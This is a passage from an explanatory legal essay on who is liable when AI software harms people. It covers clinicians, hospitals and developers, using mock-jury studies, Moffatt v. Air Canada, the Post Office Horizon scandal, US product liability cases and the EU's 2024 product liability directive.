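The gap between the highest and lowest ratings in the US samples shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize, but US adults in 2023 were considerably more forgiving of a doctor who overrode the AI. German physicians were more lenient than either lay group and rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice.

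In both experiments the patient always came to harm, so doctors who accepted the AI's advice had followed bad advice, and those who rejected it had rejected good advice. The low ratings for rejection may therefore reflect hindsight about who was right, and following AI may be less safe than the results suggest. A doctor deciding on a dose also has to consider how likely each choice is to hurt the patient. If the doctor is confident that the AI is wrong, following it to look reasonable in court would be bad medicine and could lead to a lawsuit.

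### What simulated verdicts cannot show

In a real trial, experts for each side would explain the scan or the dose, and lawyers would cross-examine them and the doctor. Tobia and colleagues' participants read a short description with no expert testimony. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, although causation is often what the parties dispute. A trial judge would also have to decide whether the jury could hear the software's error rate, information that had a large effect in Bernstein's experiment.

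The participants also answered as individuals, whereas a jury has to reach a verdict together, which can magnify differences in support for the patient. If 72.9 percent of people favor the patient, about 92 percent of randomly chosen juries of 12 would start with a majority for the patient. If 50 percent do, 39 percent of juries would. Discussion could then change some minds, and many states require unanimity or a large majority.

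The baseline is also unrealistic, because over half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, whereas patients win well under half of real malpractice trials in the United States. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments are still relevant to them because lawyers negotiate partly on the basis of what a jury might do. They are much less relevant in England, where a judge normally decides negligence cases without a jury.

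### The burden on clinicians and defensive medicine

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that assistive AI can place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but doctors must also recognize when the AI is wrong. Because people see the doctor as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator", Myers and his co-authors wrote (quoted in Bettelheim). They also noted that people consistently view physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

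This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but the evidence about how people assign blame doesn't by itself show that the blame is undue. A radiologist who ignored an obvious bleed deserves most of it. The argument that blame is undue is stronger when competent reviewers rarely catch the error, or when the hospital leaves too little time to look for it. The brain-bleed experiments covered only the radiologist's liability, so they don't show how jurors would divide the blame.

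Current US law is mostly consistent with public opinion. The legal scholar Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 table, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals currently bear the burden of liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from AI, while another 41 percent favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

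Doctors are likely to respond to the legal risk with defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Some hospitals strengthen this incentive by keeping the AI's marks permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find them.

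In the hospital with 10,000 scans, a radiologist afraid to dismiss any flag would send all 495 false alarms for further checks. Each check costs money and worries the patient. It can also delay a stroke patient's clot-dissolving drug, which works best when given early, so ordering a check to avoid liability could leave the patient disabled.

How often this happens is unknown, because the experiments measured jurors' reactions rather than doctors' behavior. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham studied came to reject fewer of the software's findings, but they may also have grown to trust the software more or checked its findings less carefully.

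AI could also reduce lawsuits by preventing the errors that lead to them. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* makes this point about software that catches a missed finding before the radiologist signs the report. If the head-scan software led radiologists to find 20 bleeds a year that they would otherwise have missed, but they wrongly dismissed 2 correct flags, those 2 patients would have stronger claims and the other 20 would have no claim over a missed bleed. Radiologists could lower the remaining risk by reading each scan before and after seeing the software's result and noting why they disagreed with it. The hospital usually determines whether they have time to do this.

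## When the hospital or other organization using the software is liable

In the missed-bleed example, the hospital bought and installed the software and decided how many scans the radiologist had to read per shift. The patient can sue the hospital for the negligence of its staff, for which it may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. The patient can also sue it for its own negligence in choosing, testing, configuring, updating or monitoring the software.

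### Liability for the staff's negligence

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. If the radiologist was careless and is the hospital's employee, the doctrine of *respondeat superior* makes the hospital liable for the same compensation as the radiologist, up to the whole $5 million. But the patient can collect the loss only once.

The rule covers technicians as well as doctors. Mello and Guha describe *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, in which a patient received a fatal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly. The defendants were the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

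The claim is harder to win if the radiologist is an independent contractor. Breault, Newbern and Mickelsen (2017), in *Torts*, summarize a Georgia malpractice case with similar facts, *Thomas v. Tenet Healthsystem GB*. A patient arrived at an Atlanta emergency room after a car crash, and a radiologist read a CT scan and found no fractures. The Georgia Court of Appeals had to consider whether the accused doctors were the hospital's independent contractors. Emergency patients can't be expected to know which doctors are contractors, so many US courts hold a hospital liable for a contractor it presented as one of its own doctors. In some states, the hospital can protect itself with a sign or consent form that discloses the doctor's status.

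Vicarious liability also requires that a member of staff was negligent. If most competent radiologists using the software would have missed the bleed, this radiologist may not have been negligent, and then the hospital is not vicariously liable for the radiologist's error. But the same evidence helps the patient argue that the hospital itself was negligent, because a hospital may be careless if it relies on radiologists to catch the software's errors when it should know that they usually don't.

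### Liability for the hospital's own failures

US courts often call a hospital's own failures "corporate negligence". In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed a hospital's duties to its patients. The hospital must take reasonable care to keep its facilities and equipment safe, select competent physicians, oversee the people who practice medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. The duty about equipment could cover software, and the duty about rules could cover the workload of the people who review its output. Not every state recognizes all of these duties.

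The closest reported case about neglected software concerns a surgical microscope. In November 2010 Henley Ambrose had surgery in Atlanta for a ruptured spinal disk. The surgeon used a microscope supplied by the hospital, and software controlled its powerful xenon lamps. According to the complaint, the ultraviolet light was too intense and burned Ambrose's back. The burns left a scar and continuing pain, which kept Ambrose from working as a model and from driving to visits for a hospice job. Ambrose sued the hospital for providing unsafe equipment, failing to update the software and failing to warn the surgeon of the risk.

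In *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014), three judges of the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed a trial court's dismissal of Ambrose's suit. The trial court had dismissed it because Ambrose had not filed an expert's sworn statement, which Georgia requires at the start of a malpractice case. Georgia courts ask whether the alleged carelessness involved professional judgment, and the judges could not say that supplying unsafe equipment necessarily did. They relied on the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Lamb v. Candler General Hospital, Inc* (1992), in which hospital employees had allegedly fitted a cataract instrument with another company's disposable parts despite the manufacturer's warnings.

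The software in Ambrose controlled the lamps that allegedly burned the patient, so Mello and Guha seem wrong to explain the result by saying that the software managed administrative functions. The ruling depended on the kind of mistake the hospital allegedly made, not on the kind of software. It only revived the lawsuit, and the judges did not find that the hospital had been careless or that an update would have prevented the burns.

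A later Georgia case had the opposite outcome. A patient suffered catastrophic brain damage from lack of oxygen during a procedure to relieve back pain, and a jury returned a $22 million verdict against the surgeon and the surgery center. ECRI's *Ambulatory Surgery* (2018) reports that Georgia's supreme court ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly instructed the jury on ordinary negligence, when a surgeon's failure to respond to a device's readings was a question of malpractice.

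By this reasoning, forgetting to install an update to the head-scan software would be ordinary negligence, while wrongly dismissing one of its flags would be malpractice. If a committee of the hospital's doctors decided how sensitive the software should be, that would probably be a professional judgment too. A malpractice claim is more expensive to bring in Georgia, because the patient needs an expert to start the suit. In some other states, the patient may also recover less for malpractice, because the legislature has capped damages for it but not for ordinary negligence.

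### The hospital's possible failures in the missed-bleed example

The patient would have to show both that the hospital was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. These are some ways the claim might go, with invented facts:

| Stage | What the hospital did | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Bought the software although published tests showed that it often missed small bleeds | The patient's bleed was large |
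| Testing | Never tried it on the hospital's own past scans | A test on 50 known bleeds would have found two or three misses, as the developer had advertised |
| Configuring | Allowed radiologists 30 seconds per scan | Experts can't see the bleed even with unlimited time |
| Updating | Left an available update uninstalled for three months | The new version misses this bleed too |
| Monitoring | Never compared the software's results with patients' final diagnoses | The software was performing as well as it had when the hospital bought it |

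Suppose the update reduced the software's misses from 5 in every 100 bleeds to 3, without creating any new ones. It would have caught 2 of the 5 bleeds that the old version missed. The patient has to prove that the update would more likely than not have caught their bleed. On those figures alone, the chance is only 40 percent, so the patient could lose even though the hospital was plainly careless.

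With software, unlike with most accidents, an expert can get around this problem by running the patient's scan through the new version to see whether it reports a bleed. This works only if the hospital kept the scan and knows which version it was using, and if the developer can still supply both versions. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to be "fastidious" about recording the model version and to monitor the riskiest tools most closely.

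Mello and Guha suggest judging a tool's risk by how often and how badly it errs, how likely someone is to catch the error, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor measures the hospital's legal risk rather than the patient's safety. Mello notes that lawyers find it harder to prove that an opaque model caused harm, so a poor but opaque model may bring fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand. A hospital that wanted only to avoid lawsuits might therefore buy the worse software.

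Monitoring can also be slow to reveal a fault when there are few cases. If the hospital sees 100 bleeds a year, or about 8 a month, a fault that raised the software's miss rate from 5 to 10 percent would raise the expected number of misses from 0.4 to 0.8 a month. The hospital could easily fail to notice for a year. A court would have to ask what reasonable monitoring could have found before this patient's scan. The developer, which can compare results from many hospitals, might have found the fault much sooner.

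### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the best-known case about a company's chatbot, no employee reviewed the chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after traveling.

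Moffatt bought a ticket there for C$794.98 and one back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and suffer a loss as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

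Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are generally liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers at work.

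Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline's argument would in effect have made customers responsible for checking the software's output. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defense failed because the airline never produced them.

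Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in all. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. The itemized figures in the decision put that difference at C$670.88, but two addition errors reduced the damages by C$20.

The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. It does not bind other courts, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The legal scholar Steve Hedley wrote to colleagues that the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed" (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Rivers also found that Air Canada had been careless, not that a company is liable for every false statement its chatbot makes. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot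 carefully might have a better defense.

It is still hard to dispute the central point, that an organization can't treat the software it uses as a separate party, and this applies to a hospital that offers patients a diagnosis. But a hospital may argue that it took reasonable care by having a radiologist check the scan, whereas Air Canada had no comparable professional to blame.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

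For two decades, Britain's Post Office blamed individuals for errors in its software. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed contractors who run local branches, began to see shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office held them personally liable. Many paid from their own savings, and others were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting, often by the Post Office itself.

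Why Media's *Post Office pays £1.3bn in Horizon redress* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted.

A rule of evidence made these cases much easier to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which the Law Commission had considered impractical. Courts then applied a presumption, which the Ministry of Justice describes in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). They assumed that the computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. In a Horizon case, the presumption worked roughly like this:

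1. Horizon showed that a branch should have held, for example, £20,000 more than it did.
2. The court presumed that Horizon was working, so the prosecutor did not have to prove it.
3. The sub-postmaster denied taking the money, but needed some evidence that Horizon had malfunctioned.
4. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's errors. A sub-postmaster who couldn't get them had little to offer except a denial.

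Formally, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for challenging the presumption is low in principle, and that if a challenge succeeds, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the record is reliable. In practice, the accused had to find a fault in a large computer system that they could not inspect. A court jailed Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmistress, in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000, although her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's errors. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

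Sub-postmasters exposed the errors by suing the Post Office as a group. In December 2019 the High Court found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, earlier challenges had failed to rebut the presumption, and Horizon's unreliability would not have come to light without the group case. Proving the computer wrong was expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law.

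The Post Office and Air Canada both failed to produce important evidence, with opposite results. Air Canada denied Moffatt's account of the bereavement fare but offered no figure of its own, so Rivers assumed that any missing evidence would have hurt the airline. When the Post Office did not disclose Horizon's errors, it benefited from the presumption that computers work correctly. Moffatt also had a screenshot and a webpage that contradicted it, whereas a sub-postmaster had only a total on a screen. Air Canada was held accountable for its software within 15 months. The Post Office began to be held accountable for Horizon about 20 years after installing it, and by then sub-postmasters had lost their savings, their jobs and sometimes their freedom.

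### Horizon in late 2026

The government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) records about £1.666 billion in payments to more than 13,300 claimants, an average of roughly £125,000. About £1.026 billion went through the main scheme for shortfalls and £319 million through the scheme for people whose convictions Parliament quashed. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by late October the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87 percent of claims were settled. People who were wrongly prosecuted have until next summer to apply.

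The state owns the Post Office, so taxpayers have paid for most of this. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Fujitsu apparently still hadn't contributed by mid-November, when a Computer Weekly headline listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported that an announcement was expected "very soon". A day earlier, the Mirror reported that Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million of public money. Part of the Post Office's contract to replace Horizon was still unsigned in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

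The inquiry's first volume covered the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard, last updated in October, that tracks the inquiry's recommendations. Individuals at the organizations may still face consequences. Police said at the end of November that their criminal investigation was focusing on 15 suspects. The Post Office's former general counsel also faces a tribunal over alleged misconduct (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Post Office former senior lawyer slammed over remote Tribunal request*).

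The benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department had not finished reviewing those cases. The government is also investigating software that branches used before Horizon.

The presumption that computer evidence is reliable is still in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025, and in March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing it. Under their amendment, a court could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Parallel Parliament's *Victims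 and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's reply that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt." In the same debate, he was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but objected that her approach would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

Progress on the rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence under the hearsay part of the rules. But the Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, did not change that part.

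One difficulty is deciding which evidence a stricter rule should cover. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project, distinguishes the direct output of a computer process, such as a Horizon shortfall, from a digital recording of something a person did, such as a text message. Requiring prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone that stored a message could slow trials for little benefit.

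The government also doubts that abolishing the presumption would have prevented the sub-postmasters' convictions. DIGIT reports that the government blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and believes no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This view is correct but incomplete. If the Post Office had needed to prove in each case that Horizon worked, someone would have had to testify to that, and defense lawyers could have demanded the error records to question that witness.

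Lord Arbuthnot also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases, which matter to hospitals. Suppose a patient sues an English hospital over a missed bleed, and the hospital blames a contract radiologist because its computer log shows that the radiologist had the scan open for only four seconds. If the radiologist disputes the log, the court will presume at first that the log is right, and the hospital holds the records that could disprove it.

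## When the developer is liable to the person harmed

In the missed-bleed example, the license's cap doesn't bind the patient, who can sue the developer directly. But the patient needs a legal ground for the claim, and US product liability law is hard to apply to software. The EU's new product liability law avoids much of this difficulty.

### Is software a product?

US product liability law developed around physical objects. In 1998 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined a product as tangible personal property sold commercially, plus things such as electricity that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Software doesn't obviously qualify. Developers license it, often run it on their own computers as a service, and in many cases supply only information. Courts have been reluctant to impose strict liability for false information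 because it could deter people from publishing.

The usual example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product.

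Courts were slow to take up that suggestion. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over an algorithm that New Jersey courts used to help decide whom to release before trial, after a man released under that system allegedly killed her son. Another federal appeals court held that the algorithm wasn't a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and it was closer to information and guidance than to a physical thing. The developer of the head-scan software sells licenses for $200,000 a year, so the first reason wouldn't protect it, but the second might.

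*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling the other way. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the company. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that the chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Setzer's mother had complained about both. Her complaints about the design included that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

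Conway also let the mother pursue Google as a component supplier, based on the allegation that Google had contributed the underlying model and helped integrate it. The ruling could matter in medicine, where many developers build their products on another company's general-purpose model.

The ruling has limited authority. Conway was a trial judge applying Florida law, and she had to assume the complaint was true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

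Still, other courts are asking similar questions. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending to AI an approach from social media addiction lawsuits, in which courts examine what each feature of the software does. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) also connects the growing number of AI lawsuits to those cases. But in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court voted 3 to 2 to dismiss product liability claims against social media companies over a mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority relied mainly on a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That law should protect a medical developer much less, because the developer's software produces its own output.

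A court following *Garcia* would have to decide whether a wrong "no bleed" result is a defect in the head-scan software or an expression within it. The comparison with aeronautical charts favors the patient, because a radiologist treats the result as an instrument reading rather than someone's opinion. The patient's lawyer would still be wise to criticize not only the false result but also the developer's choices, such as the training data, the threshold and the wording on the screen.

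If the court decides that the software isn't a product, the patient can still sue the developer for negligence, such as releasing the software without testing it on small bleeds.

### Finding a defect in a trained model

Calling software a product doesn't make it defective. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases in all, and not all of the 51 decisions they studied closely were medical. The medical ones fell into three groups:

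- **Software that manages care or resources.** In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court allowed a claim that a confusing interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.
- **Software that clinicians consult about a patient.** The head-scan software is in this group, as was the heart-screening program in *Sampson v. HeartWise*.
- **Software inside a device**, such as an implant, a surgical robot or a monitor.

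Patients often lost the device cases because they couldn't identify a specific flaw in the design. Mello and Guha also found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about a badly arranged menu could therefore affect a later case about a trained model, where the cause of an error is much harder to find. The 51 decisions can't show how often injured people get compensation, since most lawsuits settle without a court decision.

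Most states, according to Mello and Guha, also require the patient to prove that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed. With a power saw, an expert might show that a $10 guard would have prevented the injury. With a trained model, no engineer wrote the rule that missed the bleed. The model learned millions of numerical settings from examples, and nobody can point to one of them as the mistake. But people did choose the examples, the threshold and the display, and each choice suggests an alternative:

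| Alternative design | What the patient would need | The developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold for reporting a bleed | The score that the software gave this scan | It would have raised too many false alarms |
| More small bleeds in the training data | A retrained model, which probably requires the developer's data | The retrained model would miss other bleeds |
| The design of a competing product that flags this scan | Access to the competing product | The competing product is worse overall |
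| A display that gives the miss rate beside "no bleed" | Evidence that radiologists would have looked harder | Radiologists already knew that the software makes errors |

The threshold is probably the easiest choice to challenge. Suppose the software scores each scan from 0 to 1, reports a bleed at 0.50 or above, and scored the patient's scan at 0.44. An expert can show, without explaining how the model works, that a threshold of 0.40 would have flagged the scan.

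The patient also has to show that the lower threshold would have been reasonable for patients generally. Suppose that, in the hospital with 10,000 scans and 100 bleeds, it would have cut the missed bleeds from 5 to 3 and doubled the false alarms from 495 to 990, or about 250 extra false alarms for each extra bleed caught. If hospitals use the software to decide who can safely receive a clot-dissolving drug, a jury might think the trade-off worthwhile. The developer would reply that false alarms delay the drug for stroke patients who need it. Neither answer is obviously right, and a lay jury would have to choose between them after hearing experts for both sides.

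Even if a jury preferred the lower threshold, it would have to decide whether that threshold would have changed the outcome. Radiologists dismiss some correct flags, so the patient must show that this radiologist would more likely than not have acted on this one.

Some states offer an easier test, which is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works better for a collapsing chair than for a head-scan program, because ordinary consumers have no particular expectations about how many small bleeds the program will find.

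### Warnings and the learned intermediary rule

A product can also be defective because the manufacturer didn't warn of a danger. Suppose the developer advertised that its software misses 5 percent of bleeds, and that its own tests gave these results:

| Size of bleed | Bleeds in the test | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 1 | 1.25% |
| Small | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 5 | 5% |

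The advertised rate was accurate but left out what a radiologist most needed to know. If the patient's bleed was small, a claim based on that omission may be better than one for design defect, since the patient needn't prove that anyone could have built better software.

The learned intermediary rule limits such claims. In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and doesn't have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter. If the developer had given the radiologist the miss rate for small bleeds, the patient could not hold the developer liable for failing to tell the patient too.

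The rule assumes that the doctor receives the warning and can use it. With hospital software, the developer may send its test results to the purchasing department or put them in a manual that radiologists never open. Washington State's highest court dealt with a related problem in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), in which a patient suffered serious complications from robotic surgery. The manufacturer argued that warning the surgeon was enough, but the court held that the company also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. By the same reasoning, a developer should warn the hospital about anything that affects configuration or staffing, and the radiologist about anything that affects the reading of a scan.

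The patient also has to prove that a better warning would have changed what the radiologist did. The radiologist might testify that they would have looked longer if they had known. That would help the patient, but the radiologist is probably a defendant too and has a reason to shift blame to the developer. The experiments on reviewers also give some reason to doubt such testimony, since doctors trained in AI's weaknesses still followed many wrong suggestions.

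The rule applies only to warnings, so a developer can't use it to defend against a claim that the threshold was too high. It also makes little sense for software that acts without a clinician, because there is no intermediary between the developer and the patient.

### Federal approval

A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. A jury's verdict against a manufacturer can amount to such a requirement, so the law sometimes blocks, or preempts, an injured patient's claim.

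Whether federal law blocks a patient's claim against a medical device manufacturer depends largely on how the device reached the market. For the riskiest devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines evidence of safety and effectiveness and grants **premarket approval**. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval blocks most claims under state law. The patient's balloon catheter had burst during a heart procedure, and the claims over its design and labeling failed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

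Most other devices that need FDA review go through **clearance**, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that clearance generally doesn't block claims, because the FDA compares the new device with the old one and doesn't decide that its design is safe. Mello and Guha write that preemption protects certain devices the FDA has "cleared", but in the FDA's terms it mainly protects "approved" devices.

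For now, this obstacle affects few AI devices, because nearly all have come through clearance or a similar route for new types of device with low or moderate risk, including software for detecting brain bleeds. The FDA may require approval for riskier products in future. Patients would then have better evidence that the software was safe but would find it harder to sue if it hurt them.

### Software exempt from device regulation

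Some medical software never goes to the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
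4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption somewhat in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

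The head-scan software fails the first condition because it analyzes images, so it remains a device. A program that reads the patient's records and recommends a dose of the clot-dissolving drug could be exempt.

The exemption both helps and hurts an injured patient. Preemption of the kind in *Riegel* can't apply, since the FDA hasn't approved anything. But the patient loses evidence that regulation would have produced, such as test results submitted to the FDA and manufacturers' reports of injuries, and can't argue that the developer broke the device rules. Most importantly, the developer can argue, much as it could under a clinical-judgment clause, that the fourth condition required it to design the software so that a clinician could check each recommendation, and that this clinician didn't.

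If the software showed a dose without reasons, a patient suing the developer could argue that the clinician had no way to check the dose and that the developer was selling an unregulated device.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and AB 316

A court has found a way to apply employment law to Workday, a software company, without deciding whether software is a product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's hiring platform. One rejection allegedly came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplied tools and that the employers made the decisions.

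In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws treat an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the traditional employer's task of rejecting applicants. Lin distinguished this from software that merely carries out an employer's instructions, such as a spreadsheet that a manager sorts. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants over 40. She didn't decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

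*Mobley* is hard to apply to the missed bleed. Lin relied on a definition in the discrimination laws that has no equivalent in malpractice law. Workday's software also allegedly rejected people without an employer looking at their applications, while a radiologist looked at the scan. The ruling is more useful against a company whose software refuses insurance cover or sends patients home by itself. The ruling resembles SCHUFA because both courts considered what determined the outcome rather than who formally issued the decision.

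Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the kind of argument that Air Canada seemed to make about its chatbot, and a legal version of the responsibility gap.

The statute bars a developer from arguing that the model acted by itself, but the patient still has to prove negligence or a defect. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. For assistive software, arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error is a more likely defense than the one the statute bars.

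### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. Under the new directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it, uses it over the internet or pays for it as a service, and the company that develops it is a manufacturer. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

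As with strict product liability in the United States, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several parts of this definition help a patient with a claim over assistive software:

- Courts must consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable mistakes. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A radiologist who trusts the software too much is a close parallel.
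- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer therefore can't escape liability just by listing the kinds of bleed its software misses.
- If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take into account that it failed to do so. A patient could argue that this describes software for finding bleeds.

The law also helps patients prove their claims. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

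A further presumption is meant for cases like the missed bleed. If a defect, or its causal link to the harm, remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of such complexity, and add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

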